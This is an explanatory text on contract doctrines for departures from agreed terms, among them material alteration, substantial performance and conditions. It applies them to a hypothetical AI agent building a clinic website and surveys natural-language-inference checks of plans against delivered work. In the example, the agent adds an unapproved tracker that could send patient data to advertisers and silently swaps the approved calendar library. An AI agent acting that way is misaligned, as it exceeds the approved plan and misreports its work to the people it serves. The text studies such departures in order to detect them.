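Marks argues for the case-by-case approach with two hypothetical buyers. In the first example, a youth soccer league orders 1,500 shirts to sell at its annual tournament. The shirts arrive the Monday after the tournament ends, and the supplier points to a clause at the bottom of its confirmation. In the second, a plastics trader buys 5,000 metric tons of polystyrene online, and the seller cites a similar clause when it can't deliver. A rule that such clauses are always material would protect the league, but it would also release the trader from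 a clause that may be standard in its industry. The opposite rule would hold the trader to what it expected, but it might bind the league to a clause it didn't expect. It could also be unfair to the trader if the parties had made fifty earlier contracts without the clause. Getting all of these cases right requires looking at the circumstances of each sale.

The soccer example helps Marks less than it seems to, because a court that decided the league was not a merchant would exclude the clause without considering surprise. The polystyrene example is stronger because both parties are clearly merchants, and the two fixed rules still give wrong results in opposite circumstances.

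Marks admits that this approach is harder to apply and takes more of a court's time. It may also leave lawyers unable to predict how a court will treat these clauses, which is one of the problems that prompted the article. Even if every court asked about surprise and hardship, the answer could still depend on whether the buyer had mentioned its deadline. A fixed rule is easier to defend when disputes are small and frequent, since the inquiry could cost more than the occasional wrong result.

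Drafters later proposed removing the words "materially alter" from section 2-207 and asking instead which terms both parties had agreed to. Marks expected courts to answer that question with the same evidence about custom and past dealings. New York, at least, has kept the original words, according to Public.Law's copy of the statute, *Additional Terms in Acceptance or Confirmation* (2014), which the site last verified on October 31, 2026.

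### "Different" terms

Section 2-207 has a gap that matters for substitutions. A reply can be an acceptance even if it contains terms "additional to or different from" those in the offer, but the next part of the section explains only what happens to additional terms.

In *Northrop Corporation v. Litronic Industries*, Judge Posner (1994) had to fill this gap. Litronic offered to sell Northrop customized circuit boards with a 90-day warranty. Northrop accepted by telephone and said a purchase order would follow. Its standard purchase order, which Litronic had seen in earlier dealings, contained a warranty with no time limit. Northrop tested the first three boards and returned them as defective five or six months after delivery. Litronic refused to take them back because the 90-day warranty had expired.

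Most courts that have faced this problem replace both conflicting terms with the Code's default rule. The default here gave Northrop a reasonable time to reject the boards, and the trial judge found six months reasonable for such complex equipment. A minority keep the offer's term and ignore the conflicting one. Under that approach, the 90-day warranty would have applied and Litronic would have won.

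Posner preferred to treat different terms like additional ones and ask whether they were material. An unlimited warranty is materially different from a 90-day one, so this approach would also have favoured Litronic. But only California had adopted it. Posner had to predict what Illinois courts would do, expected them to follow the majority, and ruled for Northrop.

A good argument for the majority rule is that either side may have sent its form without thinking about it, so there is no strong reason to prefer one party's boilerplate, and a neutral term keeps both from profiting by a trick. Posner argues for a single test because he sees no meaningful distinction between additional and different terms, since "all different terms are additional and all additional terms are different". Comment 3 supports this reading, since it applies the material-alteration test to "additional or different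 terms". Courts applying Michigan law have also disagreed on this question.

The clinic's missing page raised the same difficulty, because it might or might not count as an omission. If the consequences of a departure depend on whether someone calls it an addition or a substitution, people will argue about the label. Asking only whether the departure is material avoids that argument, but leaves the harder argument about what is material.

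### The list in the UN sales convention

The United Nations convention on international sales of goods relies more heavily on a list. Under Article 19(3), additional or different terms are material if they relate to any of these matters, among others:

- price or payment;
- the quality or quantity of the goods;
- the place or time of delivery;
- the extent of one party's liability to the other;
- the settlement of disputes.

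The list covers different terms as well as additional ones, so the convention doesn't have the gap that troubled Posner. American courts have also divided over whether a clause excluding consequential damages is a material alteration. Under the convention it is, because such a clause plainly concerns the extent of a party's liability.

A material change has harsher consequences under the convention, however. It makes the reply a counteroffer, as it did under the mirror-image rule, whereas section 2-207 would usually preserve the contract without the added term. An immaterial change becomes part of the contract unless the person who made the offer objects without undue delay.

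The UN trade law commission's digest of court decisions (UNCITRAL, 2004) shows how courts have applied the list. German courts found a change material when a seller offered fewer pairs of shoes than the buyer had ordered, and when a reply offered "unwrapped" bacon instead of bacon. But a French court treated a reply as immaterial although it tied the price to market movements and postponed delivery of one item, changes that seem to be on the list. An Austrian court held that a change to a listed matter is not material if the parties themselves, or the customs of their trade, don't treat it as material, or if it favours the other side.

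The Austrian decision comes close to the surprise test. Under its reading, the list creates a presumption that evidence about the parties and their trade can overcome. This is probably the only workable reading, because "price" covers a difference of one cent, and almost every term in a sales contract relates to quality, delivery or liability.

### Altered documents

Older American law severely punished a party who changed a written contract after the other side had signed it. Clark, in *Handbook Of The Law Of Contracts*, explains that a party who intentionally altered a material part without the other's consent lost the right to enforce the contract, even if the change did no harm. The purpose was to deter tampering. Page, in *The Law Of Contracts*, describes a stricter rule that applied whether the change was fraudulent or innocent, and whether it hurt or helped the other side. MewDesign's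 practice of cancelling an approval whenever the code changes is equally strict.

The modern rule for documents such as checks and promissory notes is section 3-407 of the Uniform Commercial Code. Its current version, reproduced in Kansas Office of Revisor of Statutes' *Alteration*, defines an alteration as an unauthorized change that purports to modify someone's obligation. A fraudulent alteration releases the person whose obligation it affects, but after any other alteration the document remains enforceable on its original terms. Suppose someone signs a note for $100 and the lender changes it to $110. The signer still owes $100 if the change was an honest mistake, but owes the lender nothing if the lender meant to cheat. Even then, someone who bought the note in good faith, without knowing about the change, could collect the original $100. Section 286 of the Restatement (Second) applies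 similar requirements of fraud and a changed obligation to written contracts more generally.

New York keeps an older version of section 3-407 that uses the word "material". Under New York State Senate's *Alteration*, a change is material if it alters anyone's contract "in any respect", so raising the note by one dollar would be material. But under section 2-207, a new term can cost a merchant hundreds of thousands of dollars and still be immaterial.

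These two meanings fit different problems. When a merchant replies to an offer, the other side can read the reply and object to it. Someone who has signed a note has no reason to check later whether the figure on it has changed, so trade custom and reasonable expectations can't excuse even a small alteration.

### The clinic's tracker

Section 2-207 and its comments combine a list of examples with a general standard. The examples settle common clauses with little effort, while the standard covers unlisted clauses but requires evidence about the trade and the parties' history. If neither party has such evidence, the outcome depends on the default for silence. Between merchants, silence lets the added term into the contract. For non-merchants, silence keeps it out, because they are less likely to know what is customary and so less likely to spot a term worth objecting to.

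The same reasoning can apply to the tracker on the clinic's website, although the tracker is not a contract term. The clinic doesn't deal in websites, so it resembles a non-merchant. The tracker would remain a proposal until somebody at the clinic agreed to it, and the clinic's silence would not count as agreement.

If the customer were a web design firm that had hired the agent for part of a job, the tracker would become part of the agreement unless it would surprise a reasonable firm in that business. A simple visitor counter might be acceptable if most comparable sites have one. Software that sends patient information to an advertising company would be much harder to defend because the firm, like Oscar Mayer with the back taxes, couldn't tell what obligations it was taking on.

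The rule on altered documents would matter if the agent had added the tracker to the saved plan after the clinic approved it. The website would then match the saved plan, but the clinic would still be entitled to the plan it had approved.

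## The law of substantial performance

The clinic agreed to calendar library X, but the agent delivered library Y. Courts see this kind of problem most often in building disputes, where the builder has finished, some detail differs from the specification, and the owner refuses to pay.

The traditional rule favoured the owner. *Entire Contracts and the Rule in Cutter v Powell* (2019), a report on reforming that rule, defines an entire contract as one in which a party must perform completely before the other owes anything. If the rule were applied literally, a decorator who left one door unpainted could collect nothing. Under the doctrine of substantial performance, however, work with minor defects still counts as the work promised, so the owner has to pay for it, minus compensation for the defects.

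### The house with the wrong pipe

The best-known American case is *Jacob & Youngs v. Kent*. Jacob & Youngs, a building firm, built a country house for George Kent at a cost of more than $77,000. The specification called for wrought-iron pipe "of Reading manufacture". The firm finished in June 1914 and Kent moved in. The following March he learned that other factories had made some of the pipe. By then most of the pipe was inside the walls, and replacing it would have meant demolishing substantial parts of the house. Kent's architect still told the firm to redo the plumbing. The firm left the pipe in place and sued for the unpaid $3,483.46 of the price.

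The mistake came from inattention. According to the opinions in Open Casebook's *Breach*, an online collection of cases and legal rules, the firm's superintendent and the plumbing subcontractor's foreman checked the first delivery of about 1,000 feet, and it was Reading pipe. After that, the foreman ordered pipe by length without naming a maker, and neither he nor the firm checked what arrived. The house took between 2,000 and 2,500 feet. When the subcontractor later uncovered about 900 feet in the basement, cellar and attic, all but 70 feet came from other makers. Reading pipe could be told apart only by the name stamped on it every six or seven feet. The majority wrote that even Kent's architect failed to notice when he inspected the pipe on arrival, but the dissenting judges found no sign that he had examined the later deliveries.

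At trial, the firm tried to prove that the substitute matched Reading pipe in quality, appearance, market value and cost. The judge excluded this evidence and directed a verdict for Kent. An appeal court ordered a new trial. In 1921 New York's highest court went further and voted four to three to give judgment for the firm.

Judge Benjamin Cardozo, writing for the majority, held that installing the wrong pipe was a breach but did not free Kent from paying. Some promises are so central that the other side owes nothing until they are kept. Payment does not depend on other promises, so a party who breaks one still gets paid but owes compensation. Cardozo held that the effect of breaking a promise like the one about the pipe depends on how serious the departure is. The firm was entitled to payment because its departure was insignificant, and it would have lost that right if the departure had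 been substantial.

Cardozo refused to give a formula for telling important departures from trivial ones. A court has to weigh the purpose of the term, what the owner wanted from it, the builder's excuse, and how cruel it would be to enforce the term to the letter. A substitution that is trivial in plumbing might ruin a work of art. Builders have no general licence to install whatever they consider "just as good", and no change is acceptable if it frustrates the purpose of the contract.

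An owner can usually deduct the cost of fixing a defect from the balance owed to the builder. Cardozo made an exception for cases where that cost is grossly out of proportion to the benefit. In those cases, the owner can deduct only the difference in value between the building promised and the building delivered. His example was a foundation specified in Vermont granite but built partly in New Hampshire granite of the same quality. Rebuilding it would cost a great deal and add nothing to the building's value. In Kent's case, the difference in value was "either nominal or nothing", so he owed the whole balance.

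This second ruling mattered as much as the first. If Kent could have deducted the cost of new plumbing from the $3,483.46, the firm might well have collected nothing, even though it had won on the first ruling.

The contract also required the firm to replace defective work. In *Jacob Youngs, Incorporated v. Kent* (1921), a short order refusing to hear the case again, the New York Court of Appeals held that when a defect is "trivial and innocent", breaking the promise to replace it also leads only to damages.

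### What the owner asked for

Judge McLaughlin and two colleagues would have let Kent withhold the unpaid balance. They disagreed with the majority partly about fault. McLaughlin regarded the careless ordering as gross neglect, no better than a deliberate breach. He also pointed out that the firm had never shown what it would cost to replace the accessible pipe.

McLaughlin also objected to the doctrine as a whole. He argued that Kent "had a right to contract for what he wanted", even if it was a whim, and that a court that makes him pay for something else has written him a new contract. He quoted an earlier New York decision that an owner who orders a plain Doric column need not accept a more expensive Corinthian one.

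The exception for damages strengthens this objection. A personal preference often has no market value, so an owner who can claim only the difference in value may get nothing when a builder ignores it. A passage in vLex's *Ruxley Electronics and Construction Ltd v Forsyth* fairly states such an owner's complaint as "It does not satisfy my personal preference." In that case, Forsyth had ordered a swimming pool with a specified depth for diving, and the finished pool was shallower than that. Estates Gazette's *Ruxley Electronics and Construction Ltd v Forsyth and another* reports that people could still dive in it and that the property had lost no value. The House of Lords refused Forsyth the cost of rebuilding.

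The usual reply is that strict enforcement would cause a forfeiture, in which someone who has done the work loses the payment for it. Kent had lived in the house for about nine months before anyone complained about the pipe. If he had won, he would have kept the house, the plumbing and the money, while the firm could not have taken its pipe back. Cardozo also argued that few people who name a brand in a plumbing specification intend any other brand to release them from paying, and that those who do can say so.

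This reply is convincing about the payment. The amount Kent wanted to withhold was what he happened to owe at the end, which was unrelated to the pipe, and with a different payment schedule the same mistake could have cost the firm $30,000. But a court can refuse to let an owner keep the balance without valuing the owner's preference at zero, so the reply is less convincing about damages. A modest award for the lost preference would respect the specification without requiring anyone to tear down walls to replace the pipe.

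### Promises and conditions

An owner who needs Reading pipe can try to make it a condition of payment. The Restatement (Second) of Contracts defines a condition as an uncertain event that must occur before a party has to perform. In one of its examples, a cargo owner promises to pay freight on condition that the ship sails directly to Portsmouth. The ship delivers the cargo but stops at another port on the way. The cargo owner owes no freight, but the shipowner has broken a promise only if it also promised to sail directly.

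Parties don't need special words to create a condition, but "on condition that", "provided that" and "if" are common. A court can also supply a condition that the parties never wrote, such as the rule that a builder must do the work before collecting the price. Because courts create conditions of this second kind, they apply them flexibly, and substantial performance is part of that flexibility.

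When a contract's wording is unclear, courts prefer the reading that carries less risk of forfeiture. Suppose a contractor promises to pay a plumber five days after the owner pays the contractor, and the owner goes bankrupt without paying. A court will normally read the clause as setting a date for payment, not as making the plumber bear the risk of the owner's bankruptcy, so the contractor must still pay within a reasonable time. The phrase "time is of the essence" does not automatically turn a deadline into a condition.

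Courts strictly enforce conditions that the parties have stated clearly. Comment d to section 237 of the Restatement allows "no mitigating standard of materiality or substantiality" where the parties have made an event a condition. New York's highest court applied this in *Oppenheimer v. Oppenheim* (1995). Two firms had agreed that there would be no sublease "unless and until" one of them delivered the landlord's written consent to some building work. On the last day, that firm's lawyer telephoned to say that the landlord had consented, but the document arrived 23 days late. A jury found substantial performance and awarded $1.2 million, but the court threw out the claim. The firm had not lost the value of any work, so it could not avoid the condition by arguing forfeiture.

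Parties can also agree in advance which breaches will end their contract. New Jersey Courts' *Claims of Breach* (1998), a model jury instruction, cites a case in which a Dunkin' Donuts franchisee under-reported sales. The contract made this a ground for termination, and the franchisee lost the shops without compensation for their value.

Even an explicit condition may not protect the owner. Under section 229, a court may excuse a condition if enforcing it would cause a disproportionate forfeiture, unless the condition was a material part of the bargain. The Restatement gives an example in which Kent's contract is changed to make every payment "on condition that" the builder uses only Reading pipe. If a subcontractor installs identical pipe by mistake and nobody notices until the house is complete, the court may still award the builder the balance. An owner with a good reason for wanting Reading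 pipe should therefore write down the reason as well as the condition.

### Five factors and a dirty sign

Under comment d, an ordinary promise is substantially performed exactly when there is no material failure to perform it. Suppose a builder contracts to build a house for $50,000, and the owner has paid 85% as the work progressed and owes the last $7,500. If the defects are not material, the builder can claim the $7,500 and the owner can claim damages for the defects. If the defects are material, the builder has no claim to the $7,500 under the contract, though a court may award something for the benefit the owner received.

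Section 241 lists five factors for deciding whether a failure is material. A Michigan dispute shows how they work. In *Walker & Co. v. Harrison* (Smith, 1957), a dry cleaner named Harrison rented a neon sign with a clock from Walker for 36 months at $148.50 a month. Walker promised to clean and repair the sign. Soon after Walker installed it, someone hit the clock with a tomato. Harrison also complained of rust, cobwebs and children's scribbles. He telephoned repeatedly, got no service, and in October 1953 sent a telegram cancelling the contract. Walker cleaned the sign about a week later and sued for the remaining rent of $5,197.50.

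The court used an earlier, six-factor version of the list. Under the current five, the case looks like this.

| Factor in section 241 | The sign |
|---|---|
| How much of the expected benefit the injured party loses | Little: the sign was dirty for about two and a half months out of 36 |
| Whether compensation can make up for the loss | Probably, through a reduction in rent |
| How much the party at fault would forfeit | A lot: Walker had built the sign for this shop at its own expense |
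| How likely that party is to cure the failure | Doubtful while Walker ignored the calls, but it did clean the sign |
| Whether that party acted in good faith | Irritating service, but no finding that Walker neglected the sign on purpose |

The court held that the failure was not material. Harrison's refusal to pay was therefore itself a material breach, so Walker won, and Harrison lost more by refusing to pay than he had from the dirty clock. Smith warns that it is "fraught with peril" for a party to decide alone that the other side's breach is material.

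The Restatement does not weight the five factors, and it describes them as circumstances, not rules. Under the third, a failure near the end of a job, after the builder has done most of the work, is less likely to be material than the same failure at the start.

### Why a percentage isn't enough

Substantial performance depends on more than the cost of repair relative to the price, although *Hoenig v Isaacs* (1952) seems at first to support that simpler test. A decorator agreed to decorate and furnish a flat for £750. A bookcase and a wardrobe had defects that would cost about £55 to fix, roughly 7% of the price, and the client refused to pay the remaining £350. The Court of Appeal held that the client had to pay this, less the cost of the repairs. Lord Justice Denning reasoned that only a breach going "to the root of the contract", such as abandoning the work halfway, would release the client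 altogether.

In *Bolton v Mahadeva* (1972), a contractor installed central heating for £560. The house stayed too cold and the system gave off fumes. Repairs would cost £174, or 31% of the price, and the contractor refused to make them. The first judge awarded him the price minus the cost of repairs, according to isurv's *Bolton v Mahadeva*, but the Court of Appeal awarded him nothing.

The percentages are consistent with the outcomes, but the judges in the second case also considered what was wrong with the work. Lord Justice Sachs relied on the heating system's "general ineffectiveness" for its primary purpose, which was to warm the house. The flat in the first case was still decorated and furnished, despite the faulty wardrobe.

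Repair cost as a percentage of the contract price can be a misleading measure of how serious a defect is. Replacing the pipe in Kent's house would have been very expensive, yet Cardozo treated the defect as trivial. A repair can be expensive because the defect is serious or only because it is behind a wall. Conversely, a missing valve might cost 2% of the price of a heating system but leave the house without heat. The Restatement's comments therefore reject any simple rule based on the ratio of loss to price.

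After *Bolton*, Mahadeva could spend £174 on repairs and have working central heating for £386 less than he had agreed to pay. England's Law Commission criticised the decision in 1983, arguing that people should normally pay for a benefit they receive. The problem arises because the rule gives an all-or-nothing answer to a question of degree. One of the judges who decided *Hoenig* thought even that case was near the borderline, with defects of only 7%.

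### Deliberate departures

Cardozo was lenient only toward honest mistakes and held that a "willful transgressor" must accept the penalty. The Restatement's rule is less strict, since good faith is only one of its five factors. In its example, a builder completes a $250,000 supermarket but, angry about an unrelated dispute, refuses to build a compressor cover that another builder can supply for $300. The owner must still pay the outstanding $40,000, less damages for the missing cover.

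The same builder might lose in New Jersey, where the courts' instruction lets jurors find substantial performance only if the party made a good-faith effort that achieved the contract's essential purpose.

The Restatement is right that a builder's spite doesn't raise the cost of a compressor cover. But if courts treated every deliberate departure like a mistake, a builder could secretly use cheaper pipe and pay the difference only if someone found out. That risk is small in the supermarket case because the builder refused openly and saved very little. Hidden substitutions that save the builder money deserve harsher treatment.

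### Goods and the chance to repair

Buyers of goods can insist on stricter compliance with a contract than homeowners can when they hire a builder. Under the perfect tender rule in section 2-601 of the Uniform Commercial Code, a buyer whose goods "fail in any respect to conform to the contract" may reject them all, keep them all, or keep some units and send back the rest. If Kent had ordered a truckload of Reading pipe for himself and received another brand, he could have refused the delivery.

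The difference makes sense because a seller can usually take rejected goods back and sell them to someone else, while a builder can't recover pipe from inside a customer's walls. This reasoning is weaker when the seller made the goods specially for one buyer or spent heavily on shipping them.

The rule is also less strict than it sounds. Once buyers accept goods, they have to pay the contract price, and they lose any claim for a defect unless they report it within a reasonable time. They can undo the acceptance only if the defect substantially impairs the value of the goods to them. When a contract calls for several deliveries, one bad delivery ends the contract only if it substantially impairs the value of the whole. The parties can also agree to limit the buyer's remedies.

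Sellers may also have a chance to cure, which means repairing or replacing what they got wrong, sometimes even after the delivery date. A buyer who hides the real complaint can lose the right to rely on it. In one of the Restatement's examples, a buyer gives an inadequate reason for rejecting goods, so the seller doesn't fix the actual defects, and the buyer can no longer use those defects to justify the rejection.

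Outside sales of goods, a material failure normally suspends the other side's duties before it ends them, which leaves time to cure the failure. The time allowed depends on how much harm a delay would do. If a seller of publicly traded shares delivers a day late without explanation, the buyer can refuse them, because share prices move quickly. If a seller of land produces the deed a day late, that normally cures the failure, so the buyer must complete the purchase but can claim compensation for the delay.

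### Work that has to satisfy someone

Some contracts make payment depend on the customer's satisfaction, much like the agency's promise of a brochure that suits the client. Under section 228 of the Restatement, the preferred test is whether a reasonable person would be satisfied, if a court can practically determine that. Otherwise the customer may refuse the work for any honest reason.

*Morin v. Baystone*, a 1983 decision by Judge Posner included in Open Casebook's *Performance and Breach*, concerned the aluminium walls of an extension to a Chevrolet factory. The contract gave General Motors the final decision on "artistic effect" and on the quality of materials. Morin put up the walls, but General Motors rejected the finish because it looked uneven in bright sunlight from an acute angle. Baystone, the main contractor, had another firm replace the walls and refused to pay Morin the remaining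 $23,000.

Morin won because a jury found that a reasonable owner would have accepted the walls, and Posner held that this was the right test. A buyer who commissions a portrait to please himself can reject it if he is honestly dissatisfied, but the manager of a steel plant can't reject pig iron because he dislikes how the bars look. The factory wall was closer to the pig iron, since the contract specified unpainted "mill finish" aluminium, which is normally uneven, and a customer who cared about uniformity could have ordered painted walls. Morin would also have charged more if it had accepted the risk of rejection on a matter of taste.

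The contract's wording is the weak point, because "artistic effect" sounds like a matter of taste. Posner answered that the phrase came from a general-purpose form and probably wasn't meant for a plain factory wall, though he admitted this was conjecture. If the parties had clearly given General Motors the right to reject the walls on taste alone, even an unreasonable rejection would have stood.

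A contract can instead require the approval of a third person, such as an architect. The owner may then refuse to pay if the architect is honestly dissatisfied, even when other experts disagree. But if the architect doesn't inspect the work properly, or makes a gross mistake about the facts, the builder can recover the price by showing that the architect should reasonably have been satisfied.

A brochure could involve both standards. Other people can judge whether the text is legible and the prices are correct. Whether the design suits the client may be closer to the portrait, especially if the client hired the agency for its style.

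### The clinic's calendar library

The clinic's plan named library X much as Kent's specification named Reading pipe. Nothing in the plan made using library X a condition, so if the plan were a contract, a court would ask whether using library Y was a material failure. Library Y has the same functions, so if the clinic had never heard of library X when it approved the plan, it has lost almost nothing and would have to accept the website.

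The answer could change if the clinic chose X because its staff know how to maintain it. Then the expected benefit included being able to fix the calendar without outside help, and a calendar doesn't provide that just by having the same functions. Money for training might make up for the loss. If it wouldn't, the case for calling the failure material is much stronger.

The clinic should also find out how hard it would be to replace Y with X. If the agent can do that in an hour, the clinic can ask for the change before it considers refusing the whole website. If the booking system depends on Y throughout, the library is more like pipe behind a wall, because replacing it means redoing other work, although the argument from forfeiture is harder to make when the worker is software. An agent that knew the plan called for X and used Y without saying so has less claim to leniency than one that reported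 the change.

The clinic could have avoided most of this uncertainty when it approved the plan by making acceptance conditional on the use of library X "because our staff maintain it". Library Y's identical functions would then not have excused the substitution.

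## Checking with natural language inference

An exact comparison fails when a plan and an artifact describe the same thing in different words. If the clinic's plan calls for "a page where patients can book appointments" and the delivered website has "an online booking form", a program that compares the wording finds a mismatch where a person would see none. Natural language inference (NLI) compares meanings. An NLI model takes two texts, a premise and a hypothesis, and gives a probability for each of three labels. The correct label is entailment if anyone who accepts the premise should also accept the hypothesis, contradiction if the two can't both be true, and neutral otherwise.

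| Premise | Hypothesis | Label |
|---|---|---|
| The website has four pages, which contain all the planned content. | The website contains all the planned content. | Entailment |
| The website stores all patient data in the US. | The website stores all patient data in the EU. | Contradiction |
| The website has five pages and uses calendar library X. | The website has a visitor tracker. | Neutral |

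### Testing in both directions

Entailment can hold in one direction and fail in the other. "Hosting costs $38 a month" entails "Hosting costs at most $40 a month", but the second sentence doesn't entail the first, because the price could also be $35. A check therefore has to test entailment in both directions to find all three kinds of departure.

To find omissions and substitutions, the check uses a description of the artifact as the premise and each commitment as a hypothesis, as in the first two rows of the table. A contradiction suggests a substitution, while a neutral result suggests an omission, because the description doesn't establish that the agent kept the commitment.

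To find additions, the check uses the approved intent as the premise and each feature of the artifact as a hypothesis. In the third row, for example, the plan neither includes nor rules out a tracker, so the check flags the tracker as something nobody agreed to. The first direction would miss it because no commitment mentions trackers.

Substitutions don't always produce a contradiction. "The calendar uses library Y" is logically compatible with "The calendar uses library X", because a calendar could use both. A model may still label the pair a contradiction, since people who name one library usually mean that it's the only one. If the model labels the pair neutral, the check reports library X as missing and library Y as an addition, although the agent made a single swap.

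The search for additions also produces many false alarms. Hosting at $38 would satisfy the clinic, but the plan doesn't entail that exact price, so the price is labelled neutral, just as the tracker is. The neutral label can cover most of a text. *Evaluating Large Language Models on Historical Health Crisis Knowledge in Resource-Limited Settings* (2026) compared 400 sentences written by four language models with authoritative reference passages. An off-the-shelf NLI model labelled 61.5% of the sentences neutral, 32.8% contradictions and 5.8% entailed.

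### From sentence pairs to a verdict

Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021), in *SummaC*, developed a way to check whether a summary is consistent with the news article it summarizes. Applied to an agent's work, the method has four steps:

1. Split the description of the artifact into *M* statements and the approved intent into *N* commitments.
2. Run the NLI model on every pair, with statement *i* as the premise and commitment *j* as the hypothesis, and record the probability of entailment, *E*(*i*, *j*).
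3. For each commitment, keep the highest of these probabilities, which is the best support that any single statement gives it.
4. Combine the *N* results into one score.

The simpler version of SummaC takes the mean in the last step:

score = (1/*N*) × Σⱼ maxᵢ *E*(*i*, *j*)

In the researchers' example, an article supports the first two sentences of a summary but not the third. The best scores for the three sentences are 0.98, 0.99 and 0.04, which average 0.67. When the model instead processed the whole article and the whole summary together, it gave entailment a probability of 0.91, so the unsupported sentence hardly affected the result.

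Taking the minimum instead of the mean gives 0.04. The difference between the two grows with the length of the plan. If 19 of 20 commitments score 0.98 and the last scores 0.04, the mean is 0.93 and the minimum is still 0.04. If the last commitment is about which country a clinic's patient data is stored in, meeting the other 19 doesn't make up for breaking it. The minimum fits the usual understanding that the agent has to do everything in the plan. *LiveAsset* (2026), which checks agents against intents learned from users' corrections, likewise treats an intent as unmet if any one of its requirements is unmet. It also rechecks every intent after each revision, because a later change can undo something the agent got right earlier.

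Yet the mean worked better in SummaC's own tests, with a balanced accuracy of 72.1% compared with 68.8% for the minimum. Balanced accuracy is the average of the success rates on consistent and inconsistent summaries, and guessing scores 50%. A trained version that used all the scores for each summary sentence, not only the highest, reached 74.4%.

Song, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *PremiseCheck*, found the opposite when they checked whether peer review comments were true of the papers under review. In their system, a language model splits each comment into premises, and a cheaper model called Jev scores each premise against the paper. Using the lowest premise score as the comment's score gave an AUROC of 63.1%, and using the mean gave 59.4%. AUROC here is the chance that a false comment scores lower than a true one, and guessing gives 50%.

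The conflict probably arises because a single wrongly low score sets the minimum, while the mean dilutes it. When Song and colleagues replaced Jev with MiniCheck-7B, a small model trained for fact-checking, AUROC fell to 54.0%. MiniCheck gave low scores to 25.5% of the premises that didn't allege an omission, compared with 11.2% for Jev. The average comment had 3.3 premises, and one low score was enough to mark the whole comment as false. The minimum is therefore the better rule only if the scorer rarely gives a low score to a commitment that the agent has kept.

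### How false alarms add up

If an agent has kept all 20 commitments in a plan, and the check has an independent 5% chance of wrongly flagging each one, the chance that it flags none of them is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. The chance of at least one false alarm is therefore about 64%. It would be about 23% with five commitments and 92% with 50. To reduce the chance of any false alarm to 5% for a plan with 20 commitments, the false alarm rate on each commitment would have to be about 0.26%.

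Real errors are unlikely to be independent. One badly written description can cause several false alarms at once, and more of the other artifacts then pass cleanly. But the average is still one false alarm per artifact, so a reviewer has just as many to dismiss. Each flag is quicker to review if the checker shows which commitment failed instead of giving only an overall verdict.

Reducing false alarms usually means missing more departures. Oukelmoun, Semmar and De Chalendar (2026), in *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection*, describe a system called HallDetect that splits a text into claims and gives each claim this score:

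score = (strongest entailment) − (strongest contradiction)

If any claim scores zero or less, HallDetect flags the whole text. It caught 96% to 100% of unfaithful news summaries, depending on which language model extracted the claims, but 36% to 42% of its flags were false alarms. When the same NLI model processed each article and summary whole, only 17% of its flags were false alarms, but it caught 52% of the unfaithful summaries. The two methods also divide the article differently, so splitting the summary into claims may not explain the whole difference in results.

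### ContractNLI

*ContractNLI* (Koreeda and Manning, 2021) applied NLI to 607 real non-disclosure agreements, testing each against the same 17 hypotheses, such as "Some obligations of Agreement may survive termination." Annotators labelled each hypothesis as entailed, contradicted or not mentioned. For the first two labels, they also marked the sentences or list items that justified the answer, so that a lawyer could check it without reading the whole contract.

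The researchers' system used BERT, a language model from 2018. Its larger version chose the right label 87.5% of the time, compared with 67.4% for always picking each hypothesis's most common label. Its F1 score, which combines how many cases a system finds with how often its findings are right, was 0.83 for entailment but only 0.36 for contradiction. Contradictions were rare in the data, so the model had few examples to learn from. They may also be rare in an agent's work, but finding them is one of the main reasons to run a check.

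Part of the difficulty was finding the right passage. In a separate test with only two labels, entailment and contradiction, the researchers gave the model the sentences the annotators had marked. Its F1 score for contradictions rose from 0.49 to 0.62.

*LegalBench* (2023) later adapted the data for large language models. Each task gives the model a short excerpt and asks whether it supports an assertion, so the model no longer has to search a contract. The only answers are yes and no, so an excerpt that contradicts the assertion gets the same label as one about something else. A check with this format could report that a commitment had failed, but could not distinguish a substitution from an omission.

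### Specialized checkers and large language models

Many recent successors to these NLI models are small models trained to decide whether a document supports a statement, and they also give only two answers. MiniCheck is one of the best known. On about 3,000 human-labelled claims from biographies, *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) found that a version of MiniCheck had a macro F1 of 82.7 out of 100, compared with 84.0 for OpenAI's GPT-4o. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the two answers. MiniCheck was much faster and cheaper than GPT-4o.

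The gap widens when the checker has to combine several facts. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Seo, Han and colleagues, 2025) compared MiniCheck with OpenAI's o1, which had nine worked examples in its prompt. The test items came from 14 collections, grouped as follows.

| Test items (macro F1) | MiniCheck | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| AggreFact, mostly checks of AI-written text | 82.0 | 85.4 |
| SciFact, scientific claims | 89.8 | 93.2 |
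| Hover, claims that need several facts | 74.9 | 85.3 |
| CoverBench, including tables and structured data | 59.3 | 75.1 |
| All items | 81.2 | 88.7 |

Newer large models still outperform specialized checkers. In *InFi-Check*, Bai, Si and colleagues (2026) tested four specialized checkers on six benchmarks, and the checkers' average scores ranged from 79.4 to 81.4. GPT-5 averaged 85.9, while the older GPT-4o averaged 78.0. The researchers also trained a small model to name the type of each error and correct it, and it scored 83.7.

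Large models can struggle with NLI too. *Lost in Inference* (2024) tested six of them on five NLI benchmarks and found that they needed at least one worked example to reach reasonable accuracy.

A small checker may work best when given one explicit statement at a time. Song and colleagues found no significant difference between Jev (83.8% AUROC) and GPT-5.5 (81.2%) on premises that people had written out from review comments. Whole comments often mix several claims, and Jev did no better than chance on those from reviews of language-processing papers. When GPT-5.5 split the comments into premises and Jev checked them, the combination matched GPT-5.5 alone at about half the cost. Plans suit this arrangement because many of their commitments are already short, explicit statements. A large model is the better choice for commitments that depend on several parts of an artifact, whether it serves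 as the NLI model or judges the whole artifact directly.

### Word overlap

An NLI model can learn shortcuts that work on most of its training examples without tracking what the sentences mean. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2019) introduced HANS, a set of test sentences designed to expose three of these shortcuts:

- **Lexical overlap:** the premise entails any sentence made of its words. This shortcut wrongly leads from "The doctor was paid by the actor" to "The doctor paid the actor".
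- **Subsequence:** the premise entails any unbroken run of its words. It leads from "The doctor near the actor danced" to "The actor danced".
- **Constituent:** the premise entails any complete clause inside it. It leads from "If the artist slept, the actor ran" to "The artist slept".

Four popular NLI models, including BERT, behaved as if they had learned these shortcuts. *SesameBERT* (2019) suggests that sentences for which the overlap shortcut fails are too rare in a standard training set to stop a model from learning it.

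These shortcuts are a particular risk when a model compares a plan with an artifact, because the two share most of their words. If the plan is for a website that "asks for payment before it confirms the booking", a website that "confirms the booking before it asks for payment" departs from it, although the two descriptions use the same words.

A larger model doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *In-context Learning Generalizes, But Not Always Robustly* (2023) cites an experiment in which GPT-3 and the much smaller RoBERTa performed similarly on HANS after the same training.

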